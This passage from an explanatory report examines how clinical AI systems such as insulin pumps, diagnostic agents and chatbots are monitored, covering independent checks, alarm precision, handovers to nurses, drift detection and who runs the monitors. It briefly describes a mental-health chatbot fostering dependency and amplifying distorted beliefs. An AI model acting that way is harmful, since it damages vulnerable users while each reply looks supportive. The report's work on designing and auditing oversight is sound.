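A team with one of each model scored 39.3%, higher than every team of copies of a single model. For Gemini, adding copies made the results worse. When a case counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the top ten, Gemini alone scored 56.4%, three copies of Gemini scored 51.9%, and the mixed team scored 61.4%. Copies may reinforce each other's mistakes in discussion.

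The result was less impressive on the second set of cases, 165 complex reports from medical journals. The mixed team scored 36.4% and three copies of o4-mini scored 35.8%, a difference of one case. Three copies of Gemini scored 33.9%, compared with 20.0% for Gemini alone, but much of this apparent gain may have come from o4-mini rather than from extra computation. That model, which scored 32.1% alone, supervised every team and chose the final diagnoses, so the Gemini and Claude teams were not purely teams of copies.

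*First, do NOHARM* made a closer comparison by having models review their own medical recommendations, review another model's, or combine several models' answers. When the final reviewer and team size were the same, reviewing a different model's work scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review. This is the best evidence here that independence helps beyond the benefit of extra work, although the gain is modest. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, and careless combinations of models could perform worse than a single model.

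In all these experiments, the team members read the same case description, so the results may understate the value of a nurse or a second sensor, which can add new information about the patient.

The experiments also suggest a reason to keep alarms separate from discussion. Yuan and colleagues found that the mixed team gained more correct diagnoses than it lost. On most sets of cases, however, it lost some that the best single model or team of copies had found, because several agents agreed on a wrong answer. In a monitoring system, a lone objection may be the important one. It still triggers a response under the either-alarm rule, whereas a team that has to reach agreement may dismiss it.

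### Whether layers weaken each other

One objection to combined designs is that people may do each check less carefully because the others exist. A nurse who knows that software is checking the pump may look at the patient less often. A supplier may set a loose threshold because a clinician will review the output, while the clinician assumes that the software has already removed the obvious errors. When this happens, the sensitivity each check had on its own no longer applies.

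In the 10,000-action example, the monitor alone misses 30 of the 100 unsafe actions, and adding the self-check under the either-alarm rule reduces the misses to 12. If the monitor becomes less vigilant and its sensitivity falls from 70% to 45%, the two together miss 22 of the 100 (0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22). That loses more than half of the expected improvement, but the combination still misses fewer unsafe actions than the monitor alone did at 70% sensitivity.

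If the errors are independent, adding the self-check would make things worse only if the monitor's sensitivity fell below 25%. If a wrong record hides 20 of the unsafe actions from both checks, that threshold rises to 40%. So the objection is a good reason to measure the checks while they work together, but a weaker reason to avoid using both.

A new layer of monitoring is sometimes meant to replace an old one. In the call for ADVOCATE proposals, the supervisory agent's overarching goal is to move beyond having clinicians approve AI outputs before treatment. One practical reason is that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, so an agent that waits for one to approve every dose would do little to improve access. But a supervisory agent that replaces clinician approval should be compared with the clinician, and it may detect different errors.

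John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight" raises serious safety concerns, as Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports. Haider Warraich, who manages ADVOCATE, thinks the supervisory agent is the harder part of the programme to develop. Withdrawing clinicians on a fixed date would therefore be risky. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed rule-based layer for supervising clinical agents, instead ties the agent's autonomy to continuously measured outcomes. It is a proof of concept, with no claim yet that it makes care safer or reduces work.

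Designers can make one check less likely to rely on the other by withholding each result until both checks are finished. The eye councils did this in their first stage, when the models answered separately. On a ward, a nurse could examine the patient and judge what the blood sugar target should be before looking at the pump's target. This takes longer than confirming a number on a screen, but it gives the septic patient a check that doesn't start from the pump's assumption.

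A hospital can also test the layers separately while both are in use. It could put a known error in a simulated case, turn off the software's alarm for that case, and see whether the clinician notices the error. If clinicians catch 70% of such errors before the hospital introduces the software and 45% a year later, the hospital knows that the software has weakened clinicians' own checking and can estimate how much protection remains.

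## False alarms and what should follow an alarm

An extra layer of monitoring usually means more alarms, and too many false alarms can make staff slower to respond to real ones. The share of alarms that are justified depends on both how common unsafe actions are and how good the monitor is.

### Rarity and precision

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows its average results for 10,000 actions.

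| Unsafe actions | Justified alarms | False alarms | Precision | Alarms to check per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 450 | 61% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 70 | 495 | 12% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 500 | 1.4% | 72 |

An alarm multiplies the odds that an action is unsafe by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.70 ÷ 0.05, or 14. If one action in 100 is unsafe, the odds are 1 to 99 before the alarm and 14 to 99 after it. Better sensitivity barely helps, because even a monitor that caught every unsafe action would have a precision below 2% in the last row. For half of the original monitor's alarms to be correct in that row, it could flag only about 7 in 10,000 safe actions.

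A supplier that tests this monitor on cases where one action in 10 is unsafe could truthfully report a precision of 61%, but the monitor's precision would be 1.4% in a hospital where one action in 1,000 is unsafe.

At that error rate, an insulin pump that makes 288 decisions a day would produce about 14 false alarms a day and one justified alarm every five days. In practice, alarms tend to come in runs, so the totals depend on how evaluators count them. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) divides each patient's stay into eight-hour blocks and counts at most one alarm per block. A hospital comparing two monitors should check that their suppliers count alarms the same way.

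### Setting the threshold

An alarm is worth raising if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of a needless response. Let *p* be the probability that an action is unsafe, *B* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of responding if it isn't. The monitor should raise an alarm when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

The threshold is about 5% if *B* is 20 times *C*, and 33% if *B* is only twice *C*. Because *C* depends on the response, one monitor can have several thresholds. It might message a nurse at 5%, which briefly interrupts their work, and block the action only at 33%.

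*B* covers only the harm that a response can still prevent, so it shrinks as time passes. Waiting for another reading reduces false alarms but uses up some of the time left to respond. In a neonatal unit in Kenya, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of these, but it would also have delayed every longer alarm. Some of the short alarms may also have ended because a nurse acted.

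Waiting five minutes for a second reading does little harm when blood sugar is moderately high, but the monitor should respond to the first reading when it is very low. A check on a draft letter can take until someone needs the letter.

The formula treats each alarm separately, but the tenth needless alarm in a shift probably does more harm than the first. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) therefore proposes that developers agree on an alert budget with clinical staff before they train a model. In its example, a model scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day. If 5% of scores trigger an alert and a fifth of the alerts are useful, staff get six alerts a day, about five of them needless. If staff will accept only two alerts a day, the model can flag at most 1.7% of scores.

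An alert budget can also show that a monitoring plan won't work. Twenty insulin pumps would make 5,760 decisions a day. If one in 1,000 were unsafe and each needed its own alert, even a perfect monitor would send about six alerts a day, which would exceed a budget of two. The unit would have to get better pumps, let software handle some of the errors, or accept more interruptions.

### Alarms and overrides in hospitals

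Intensive care staff already hear many alarms. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (2024) reports about 123 per bed per day in ordinary surgical and medical units and up to 157 in COVID-19 units. A study cited by Mamdani and colleagues found 45.5 per patient per hour, or nearly 1,100 a day, so the count seems to depend heavily on what researchers include.

Most of these alarms need no action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) reports that less than 23% of them do. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites earlier studies estimating that 72% to 99% of alarms need no action, and recent reviews estimating up to 94%.

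An alarm can be correct and still need no action, so high precision doesn't guarantee that staff will find the alarms useful. For example, a patient's oxygen level may drop and then recover within seconds. In one study cited by *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024), 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. A monitor for an AI agent could have the same problem if it correctly reports a missing follow-up date that a doctor is already adding.

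Infusion pump alarms are less precise than those of most devices. In the study with 45.5 alarms an hour, pump alarms had a precision of 7.6%, compared with 36.2% for all devices combined.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, examined a different kind of alert, which appears when a nurse programs an infusion pump with a dose or rate outside preset limits. Across 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020, the pumps gave about one alert for every three infusions, and staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts that could be overridden. Another study, cited by Mamdani and colleagues, found only one programming alert for every 48 infusions, so a hospital's settings may greatly affect the alert rate.

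Some alerts were hard limits, which staff can't override. These made up 68% of what Souza and colleagues call "good catches", alerts that led someone to reprogram the infusion. But the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, so the figure doesn't show that hard limits are better at identifying errors. Staff can also get around a hard limit by switching off the pump's dose-checking software. All the researchers worked for Baxter, a healthcare company, and the data came from a single pump platform.

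Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of them, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again. An override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors used good judgement or acted out of habit.

But repeated false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026), a survey of 92 nursing staff in São Paulo, 84.8% of nurses and 69.5% of nursing technicians reported that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response.

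Training may help only a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) classed a response as ineffective if a nurse silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off an alarm without investigating it. After nurses received a manual, the share of ineffective responses fell from 61.1% to 53.1%.

Alerts may be more useful if they are more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes alerts for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts. The acceptance rates work out from the published counts to 96% when the patient had not used such a drug before and 40% when the patient had. One possible reason is that an alert gives the doctor little useful information if the patient has already tolerated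 the drug. Differences between medical specialties may also explain part of the gap.

### Five responses to an alarm

| Response | What happens to the AI's action | Main cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | It goes ahead, and someone reviews it later | The reviewer's time |
| Warn | It goes ahead unless someone intervenes | An interruption, and less trust in the next warning |
| Return for revision | It waits while the AI tries again | Delay, or a change for the worse |
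| Block | It doesn't go ahead unless someone releases it | The patient may miss treatment |
| Take over | A clinician or backup controller replaces the AI | The replacement may do worse |

Logging is suitable for minor errors and for finding patterns. A warning works only if someone notices it and acts on it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) concludes that alerts are likely to work better when they interrupt the prescriber than when they are passive, although more interruptions also mean more alert fatigue.

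Returning an action for revision suits language-model agents because it needn't involve a clinician. In the Charité simulation, it also kept the many unnecessary blocks from reducing the number of tasks completed correctly. However, *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* describes an episode in which four unnecessary blocks left a summary unsaved. Revision doesn't help with a pump that uses a fixed formula, because the pump would only calculate the same rate again.

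Blocking is effective, but it can delay treatment. A trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 2006 and 2007 tested an alert that made it hard to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can increase its effect. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The trial had produced only 342 alerts when the university's review board stopped it after six months because the alert had delayed a drug that four patients needed, although none came to harm.

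*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (2018) describes hard stops, or blocks, that let a clinician continue after a required step, such as consulting a pharmacist. The consultation gives a second person the chance to catch a false alarm, but the hospital needs a pharmacist who can answer quickly.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Blocking a draft note usually does not harm the patient, because treatment continues and a clinician can correct the note later. But it can do harm if the note is urgent, such as one reporting an unexpected embolism. Every blocked draft therefore needs a deadline for human review.

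Stopping an insulin infusion, unlike leaving a draft unsent, changes the patient's treatment, because insulin given into a vein wears off quickly while feeding and infection continue to raise blood sugar. Stopping is the right response to very low blood sugar, but if blood sugar is high and rising, stopping would let it rise further. If the sensor fails while blood sugar is steady, a fixed rate may be safer for a short time.

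*Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (2026) suggests a similar safe mode for blood pressure drugs, in which the system gives the drug at a fixed rate within set limits and sounds loud alarms. It also notes that someone nearby generally has to notice the alarm on current pumps, because they don't routinely contact staff elsewhere.

A monitor with the power to act can cause harm through its own errors. For example, a second glucose sensor that reads too low could repeatedly stop an insulin pump when the patient needs insulin. If the monitor's precision is 12%, it intervenes needlessly about seven times for every justified intervention, so its interventions help overall only if a justified one prevents at least seven times as much harm as a needless one causes. At a precision of 1.4%, the ratio is about 70. Designers should analyse the monitor's failures as carefully as the pump's.

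People can make the same mistake. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an operator who doesn't understand what an autonomous system is doing may take over when it is behaving safely and make it less safe.

### Handing the pump over to a nurse

*Handling change during operation*, the SAM project's guidance from the University of York, lists what designers and hospitals need to decide before an AI system hands control to a clinician. It leaves them to choose the values, so the figures below are invented.

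The first decision is where to set the soft and hard limits. In the earlier example, the nurse had an hour between the soft limit of 12 mmol/L and the hard limit of 14. If blood sugar rose three times as fast, the nurse would have 20 minutes. A warning based on the forecast time to the hard limit would account for the faster rise.

That time has to cover noticing the alarm, reaching the patient and understanding the problem. *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* (2025) reports average response times of 1.81 to 2.51 minutes for different types of infusion alarm. Some responses take longer than the average, and a nurse who has arrived may not yet be ready to take over. Hawkins and colleagues note that drivers can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking control. A nurse who has to check the feed, the other drugs and the recent blood results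 will need much longer.

Designers must then specify how long the transfer can last and which of the guidance's three options the pump follows in the meantime:

- **Keep adjusting the rate.** This makes sense if the pump is working properly but nearing the limit of its authority, and is dangerous if its sensor is wrong.
- **Hold the current rate.** This doesn't rely on new calculations, but it could cause severe harm if blood sugar is falling.
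- **Return to the last rate known to be safe.** That rate may no longer suit the patient.

If the time runs out before anyone responds, the pump should enter its safe state and the alarm should go to another member of staff. Insulin delivery can continue even if the AI is switched off. Keeping the AI in "hot standby", where it keeps running without controlling the pump, makes it easier to return control later, but the display must make clear that the nurse is in charge. Hawkins and colleagues warn that uncertainty about who has authority can lead to unsafe actions.

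The guidance also calls for criteria for returning control to the AI. A hospital might require a blood test that matches the sensor reading, two hours of stable blood sugar, an explanation for the original alarm and a nurse's approval.

An audit log may be needed to support the handover. It should identify the clinical values, conditions and settings that influenced the system. At the bedside, the nurse needs a short summary of recent blood sugar readings, insulin doses and the reason for the alarm, rather than a list of all 288 daily decisions. The full record should be available for later investigation.

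The AI's forecast is useful at some of these steps, but each step also needs a backup that works when the forecast is wrong or missing.

| Step | What the AI can contribute | What must work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | An early warning from its forecast | A warning level on a separate sensor |
| Hard limit | Nothing that safety should depend on | A separate sensor and a way to override the pump |
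| Transfer | Continued dosing, if its data are sound | A preset rate and a separate timer |
| Safe state | Calculations in standby | Manual controls |
| Return of control | A report that it is ready | A blood test and a nurse's approval |
| Audit log | Its forecasts and reasons | A separate record of readings, doses and alarms |

A crashed AI can't report its own failure, so the pump needs a separate timer that raises an alarm if the AI stops sending a regular signal. The separate sensor is still necessary because the timer wouldn't detect a wrong dose.

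The University of York also recommends practising handovers in simulation and in dry runs on the ward, and reviewing any handover that leads to an incident or near miss.

### Leaving the intended conditions

A handover may also be necessary when the patient no longer fits the conditions for which developers showed the system to be safe. Under the SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, developers have to demonstrate that the system can recognise when this happens. Where the system can't measure a condition directly, it may use a substitute. A self-driving car, for example, can treat the fastest automatic wiper setting as a sign of heavy rain. An insulin pump might treat the start of an adrenaline infusion as a sign that the patient has become much sicker.

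Developers should test whether the system recognises the boundary too early, too late or by mistake, both as it approaches the boundary and as it crosses in either direction. They also need to prevent "flip-flopping", in which the system switches rapidly between the two sides. For example, if the pump is approved only for patients below a certain adrenaline dose and a patient's dose hovers around that limit, control could pass back and forth all night. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside its conditions for a minimum period. The pump could hand over as soon as the dose exceeds the limit, and become eligible to resume only after the dose has stayed below the limit for four hours.

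An autonomous system can create danger by keeping control or by handing it over. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that needs a wide enough channel to operate autonomously. It might stay in control when the channel becomes too narrow, or hand over in a wide channel when the crew isn't ready. They also identify a transition that should never happen, in which a system under manual control starts operating autonomously outside its intended conditions. For the pump, this means a nurse's approval shouldn't be enough to restart automatic dosing if the patient is still outside the conditions intended for it.

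SACE also requires a "minimum risk strategy" for operation outside the boundary. Sometimes the system can return inside the boundary, as when an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep rises again. An insulin pump can't reverse a patient's sepsis, so it needs another strategy, such as tighter limits on changes to the insulin rate and more frequent blood tests until a nurse takes over.

Handing over to a person isn't always the safest choice. Hawkins and colleagues point out that rare handovers give people little practice and tend to happen in the situations that demand the most skill. A nurse who hasn't adjusted an insulin infusion by hand for six months may have to do it next for the sickest patient on the ward.

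### Fallback modes in the FDA guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has non-binding guidance for devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, including insulin systems. The guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), makes no specific recommendations about machine learning but advises manufacturers to discuss it with FDA.

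A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. The FDA recommends that this mode never interfere with a user who needs to take over. Manufacturers should allow for the user's training, reaction time and access to the controls, and verify that users can carry out the tasks expected of them.

In an FDA example, a drug-delivery device's sensor becomes disconnected. The device can notify the user and continue the drug at a predetermined level. It should also show why it changed mode, how to fix the problem, how much drug it has delivered and how the patient's vital signs have changed. Before automatic control resumes, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, an insulin pump might add a full dose to insulin that the nurse has just given.

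A fallback mode helps only if the device detects the fault, and a pump working toward the wrong target may not detect one. Two other FDA recommendations partly address this. One is to tell the user when a device has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target. This applies to the case the Derby staff member raised, in which a patient's blood sugar was still 25 at the maximum rate, although the guidance doesn't specify a time limit.

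The other is to show how much treatment the device is giving and has given, with alarms if necessary, because automatic control can hide a patient's decline. Suppose a pump keeps blood sugar at 8 mmol/L, but the insulin rate needed to do so doubles overnight. A blood sugar alarm would not sound, even though the growing need for insulin could mean that an infection is getting worse. A separate alarm on the insulin rate would prompt a nurse to examine the patient. That alarm would not help a patient whose pump is holding a steady rate and meeting a target that is too loose.

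## Slow failures and who runs the monitor

Some failures never trigger an alarm, because each decision looks acceptable on its own. Finding them requires comparing many cases, or following one patient's use of an AI system for months. Manufacturers, hospitals and outside bodies could each do this, but they hold different data and have different reasons to look.

### Failures that no single case reveals

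Harvey (2026) points out in *Sharp focus* that when a hospital's patients or data differ from those a model learned from, its performance can decline unnoticed for months. Suppose reviewers check 500 of an agent's discharge letters each month and normally find serious errors in 4% of them, or 20 letters. That count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4 letters, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 34 letters. If the error rate rises to 6%, the average becomes 30 letters, and the alarm goes off in only about one month in four.

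Adding up six months of reviews makes the change much clearer. The alarm limit is then 153 errors in 3,000 letters, and a 6% error rate would produce about 180. But by then, about 60 more patients have had a serious error in their letter, counting only the reviewed letters.

An average can also hide poor results in one group of patients. If an AI system is right for 96% of 9,500 patients but only 80% of another 500, its overall accuracy is still 95.2%. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, describe sepsis and risk-scoring models that may underestimate risk in non-white patients, which leads to fewer alerts and later treatment. Clinicians can't question an alert that never appears. Joyce and colleagues recommend treating this bias as a patient safety risk, and note that it can also affect other groups, such as rural patients or those with a particular type of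 insurance.

With a chatbot, harm can build up over a long relationship. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) describes how a chatbot that gives mental health support might foster a dependency that displaces human relationships, reinforce a user's avoidance of difficult situations, or amplify distorted beliefs by repeating them back. Each reply may seem supportive, so a filter that scans messages for signs of suicide or self-harm wouldn't flag any of them.

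Williams and colleagues suggest copying clinical supervision, in which an outside colleague regularly reviews a therapist's work and follows how patients are doing over time. A chatbot monitor would compare one user's conversations over weeks. It might count how often the user asks for reassurance about the same worry, or detect that the user has stopped mentioning friends. Researchers have begun to measure such patterns, but Williams and colleagues report that systematic monitoring of psychological outcomes is still rare once a chatbot is in use.

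### What the AI can detect and what needs outcomes

An AI system can detect changes in the data it receives. Besides checking each patient against the training data, the pump's software could raise an alarm if the average age, kidney function or starting blood sugar of its patients moves away from the training average. It could also monitor its outputs for changes, such as a fall in average confidence. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on tools for detecting changes in inputs, monitoring outputs and finding the causes of a change in performance.

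But a change in the inputs doesn't always make performance worse, and performance can drop without any visible change in the inputs. If a ward switches to a feed with more sugar and nobody records the change, the pump's forecast errors would soon reveal a problem. Most AI systems get no such feedback. If an agent leaves the stop date for a blood thinner out of a discharge letter and the patient returns a week later with bleeding, the agent's inputs and confidence may never show anything unusual.

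The pump receives only blood sugar readings, but the hospital's records show whether patients caught infections, how long they stayed and whether they survived. Those records could reveal the septic patient's problem. If pumps hold hundreds of septic patients to a target that is too loose, those patients may do worse than similar patients whose insulin a nurse adjusted by hand. The comparison has to be with other septic patients, because sepsis makes outcomes worse whatever the pump does. The problem would also be discovered too late to help the patients already treated.

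Guidance from the Norwegian Directorate of Health includes both technical and clinical measures. The technical measures cover the quality of the inputs and any changes in them, while the clinical ones include recording where an AI system's predictions differ from what happened to the patient.

Outcome records also have faults. Tran (2026), in *From eminence to evidence to intelligence-based medicine*, cites an evaluation of emergency department visits in which only 66.8% of the diagnostic codes were fully accurate. If staff begin to code diagnoses differently, an AI system could appear to drift when only the coding has changed. Tran therefore wants clinicians to review patients' charts to establish the right answer, and to record how certain they are of it. A correct warning can also look wrong in the record if staff prevent the deterioration it predicted.

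### Manufacturer, hospital or outside body

| | Manufacturer | Hospital | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | The model's inner workings and trends from many sites, but few patient outcomes | Full records and outcomes, but only for its own patients | Combined results from many hospitals, often without individual records |
| Expertise | Knows the model best | Knows the patients and the ward, but may have no AI specialists | Can employ specialists whom a small hospital couldn't afford |
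| Incentives | Gains from fixing faults, but also from reporting few | Wants safe care, but has already paid for the product and may fear lawsuits | Has no product to defend, unless manufacturers fund it |
| Cost | Spread across all customers | Falls on each hospital | Shared, but someone has to agree to pay |

A manufacturer's incentives are a particular problem when it monitors for slow failures, because it may measure success by the same figures that should cause concern. Williams and colleagues argue that the main commercial signal for chatbots is sustained use. That measure would not distinguish a user who has become dependent on a chatbot from a satisfied customer.

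Hospitals have the outcome data but not always the people to analyse it. The staff who chose a product may also be reluctant to find fault with it. Joyce and colleagues recommend that one team introduce the AI system and another oversee it, with no shared members if possible. This separation resembles the independent department in IEC 61508.

Suppliers and hospitals may not agree on who should do the monitoring. Future Medicine's *The Next Frontier of Medical AI* describes an exercise in which experts played either suppliers or hospitals and responded to an invented AI failure. The two sides turned on each other because nothing clearly divided their responsibilities. Haris Shuaib, the chief executive of the monitoring company Newton's Tree, doubts that NHS hospitals can afford to monitor data quality for AI when they don't do it for anything else. His company sells a service that would meet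 this need, so it has an interest in the argument.

Besides their financial problem, small hospitals treat too few patients to reliably tell a rise in errors from chance. Suppose an AI system's error rate in one group of patients doubles from 4% to 8%, and a small hospital treats 50 such patients a year. It would expect four errors instead of two, but even at the old rate it would see four or more about one year in seven. Ten such hospitals together would expect 40 errors instead of 20, and at the old rate they would almost never see that many.

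According to Joyce and colleagues, the American College of Radiology already runs a registry that automatically collects results for certain types of AI from participating organisations, reports back to each one, and can identify trends sooner than any of them could alone. They warn that an "AI divide" will grow unless hospitals with fewer resources get technical support. They also suggest matching the monitoring effort to the risk, so a small hospital might rely on staff feedback for a low-risk tool and reserve closer checks for something like an insulin pump.

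### FAMOS in Leeds and Glasgow

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) gives all three parties a view of the same data. Newton's Tree built it to monitor other companies' products and tested it on chest X-ray software from two suppliers, Qure.ai and Annalise, at NHS hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. The test was part of a pilot programme run by the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes three measures that the service tracks:

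- the quality of the images that go into the AI software, including unusual ones
- the software's results over time, to detect drift
- how often clinicians agree with the software, since very high agreement may be a sign of automation bias

A hospital can see trends for every AI product it uses and look into the data behind them. A manufacturer sees anonymised trends for its own products at all sites, and regulators see combined trends. In Leeds, the measures appeared within 20 seconds of the software's result, according to Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*.

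The published results are interim. Glasgow's X-rays had twice as many image artefacts, such as visible jewellery, as those from Leeds. Glasgow's data also fell into four clusters, probably because the images came from four hospital sites. An average for Glasgow could therefore hide a problem at one site.

Clinicians' agreement with the software rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. Glasgow's four readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Leeds had three radiographers with more than 10 years' experience and one trainee, all working office hours. The MHRA concludes that the rise may suggest susceptibility to automation bias, but cautions that a single reader could account for it. Shuaib is less cautious in an article on the Leeds website, stating that one site showed higher automation bias.

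The trend alone can't establish that. Agreement would also rise if the trainees were learning that the software is usually right, or if they were getting better at reading X-rays. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need the correct diagnosis for each image to check whether the trainees increasingly followed the software when it was wrong.

FAMOS has shown that hospitals can collect and display these trends quickly. Its interim results don't show how many failures it caught, how many false alarms it raised or whether patients benefited. The MHRA also found no clear method for deciding how large a change should trigger a response. None of the three measures uses patient outcomes, so if the software and a clinician both miss the same tumour, the dashboard counts the case as agreement.

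### Monitoring a capability instead of a task

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, and monitoring each task separately would be expensive. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping tasks by the capability they depend on, such as summarising or translating, and monitoring each group as a whole.

In their example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three, but too rarely for any one task to show a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the model leaves things out once the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then shortens the input for all three tasks. Combining reports across tasks has the same statistical benefit as combining data from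 small hospitals.

Kellogg and colleagues also question whether the usual idea of drift applies to language models. Developers train a traditional model on a particular group of patients, and its performance declines as patients come to differ from that group. A general language model had no such group. Its performance is more likely to vary with the instructions it receives, outdated knowledge and how staff use it. A monitor that tracks only changes in the patients might therefore miss the changes that matter most.

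This is a proposal, and the example is hypothetical. Combining tasks could also hide a fault that affects only one of them, so a hospital would still need to check each task separately. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk uses will probably need their own monitoring. For the rest, they suggest that other language models screen the outputs frequently and people review the flagged cases. In such a cascade, nobody would review an error that the screening model missed.

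Kellogg and colleagues warn that if clinicians lose the skill to do a task without AI, a hospital may be unable to switch off a model that has deteriorated, whatever kind of monitor it uses. They therefore recommend that staff regularly practise important tasks without AI.

### A separate auditor for emergency departments

Tran proposes a more independent design, in which one algorithm advises clinicians during care and a "mathematically distinct" one audits it afterwards. The auditor would compare the first algorithm's advice with what the clinicians decided and what happened to the patient. A board with no connection to the system in use would oversee the audit and could pause or withdraw the AI. Tran argues that an AI system that evaluates its own clinical impact has a conflict of interest and may build its errors into later versions.

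The auditor would send a case to a person if the two algorithms disagreed substantially, the first algorithm's calibration had worsened, or the case was high-risk. Tran estimates that people would review about 5% of visits. In a department with 200 patients a day, that would be 10 cases, or two and a half hours of work at 15 minutes each. The proposal also includes tracking how often clinicians override the AI, as another check for automation bias.

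The main strength of this design is that the auditor has access to the outcome, which the first algorithm couldn't have had. Two models that read the same record tend to make the same mistakes, but a record that now shows a missed heart attack gives the auditor strong evidence of an error. The auditor may still miss errors that leave no trace in the record, for example if the patient goes to a different hospital. Tran reports no test of the auditor, and the 5% is an estimate.

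### ECRI's error reports and device tracking

ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, is involved in two projects that could provide an outside view. Since 1972 it has run a network for reporting problems with medical devices, and in August 2026 it added a way to report AI errors. ECRI's staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If a device poses a risk, they also alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

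ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety and risk. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and can't give an error rate, but the share who were unsure suggests that many organisations have no reliable way to detect wrong or misleading outputs.

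Error reports describe errors that someone noticed, but not how many times the AI was used, so they can't be used to tell whether an error rate is rising. They are also unlikely to include much drift, since each case looks normal to the person who would have to report it.

The other project could help with that. In December 2026, ECRI announced a contract with the FDA to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. In *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, Yesil (2026) writes that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central way to track them once hospitals start using them. ECRI plans to analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and post the results on public dashboards. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the project has no results yet.

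### Checking the monitor

A monitor can also deteriorate, so having no alarms may mean that the AI is safe or that the monitor has stopped working. Hospitals can test the monitor by inserting errors, auditing cases it passed and repeating its validation after updates.

**Inserted errors.** If a monitor catches all 60 faults that testers insert, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be as high as 5%. To test a monitor of slow failures, testers could replay a year of stored pump data with a sensor error that grows by 0.1 mmol/L each month, and count the months until the alarm sounds. Such tests cover only the kinds of fault that testers thought to insert.

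**Random audits.** These can find faults that nobody expected. In the earlier example, the independent monitor caught 70 unsafe actions and passed 9,435 actions, including 30 unsafe ones. Suppose that happens every month, and clinicians review 500 of the passed actions at random. They would usually find one or two errors, and in about one month in five they would find none. If they found 10 errors in six months, the estimate would be

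missed errors per month = (10 ÷ 3,000) × 9,435 ≈ 31.

The monitor's estimated sensitivity is then 70 ÷ (70 + 31), or 69%, although the true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. An audit this size could detect that a monitor has failed badly, but not that its sensitivity has fallen from 70% to 65%.

**Validation after updates.** The Norwegian Directorate of Health recommends testing each new version of an AI system on a fixed set of cases, and updating that set when necessary. The monitor needs the same test, both alone and together with the system it monitors. If a supplier changes how an agent phrases its letters, an unchanged reviewing model that worked well on the old letters may miss errors in the new ones. Kellogg and colleagues note that hospitals may not know when a supplier has updated a language model. Running the same test cases every week would give a hospital a chance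 of noticing.

Hospitals also need to check their human monitors. Marcus Schabacker, who leads ECRI, gives the example of a hospital that requires a clinician to look at every X-ray the AI has read. A clinician's brief glance doesn't show how often clinicians catch important errors, so the hospital needs to audit whether the review works (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

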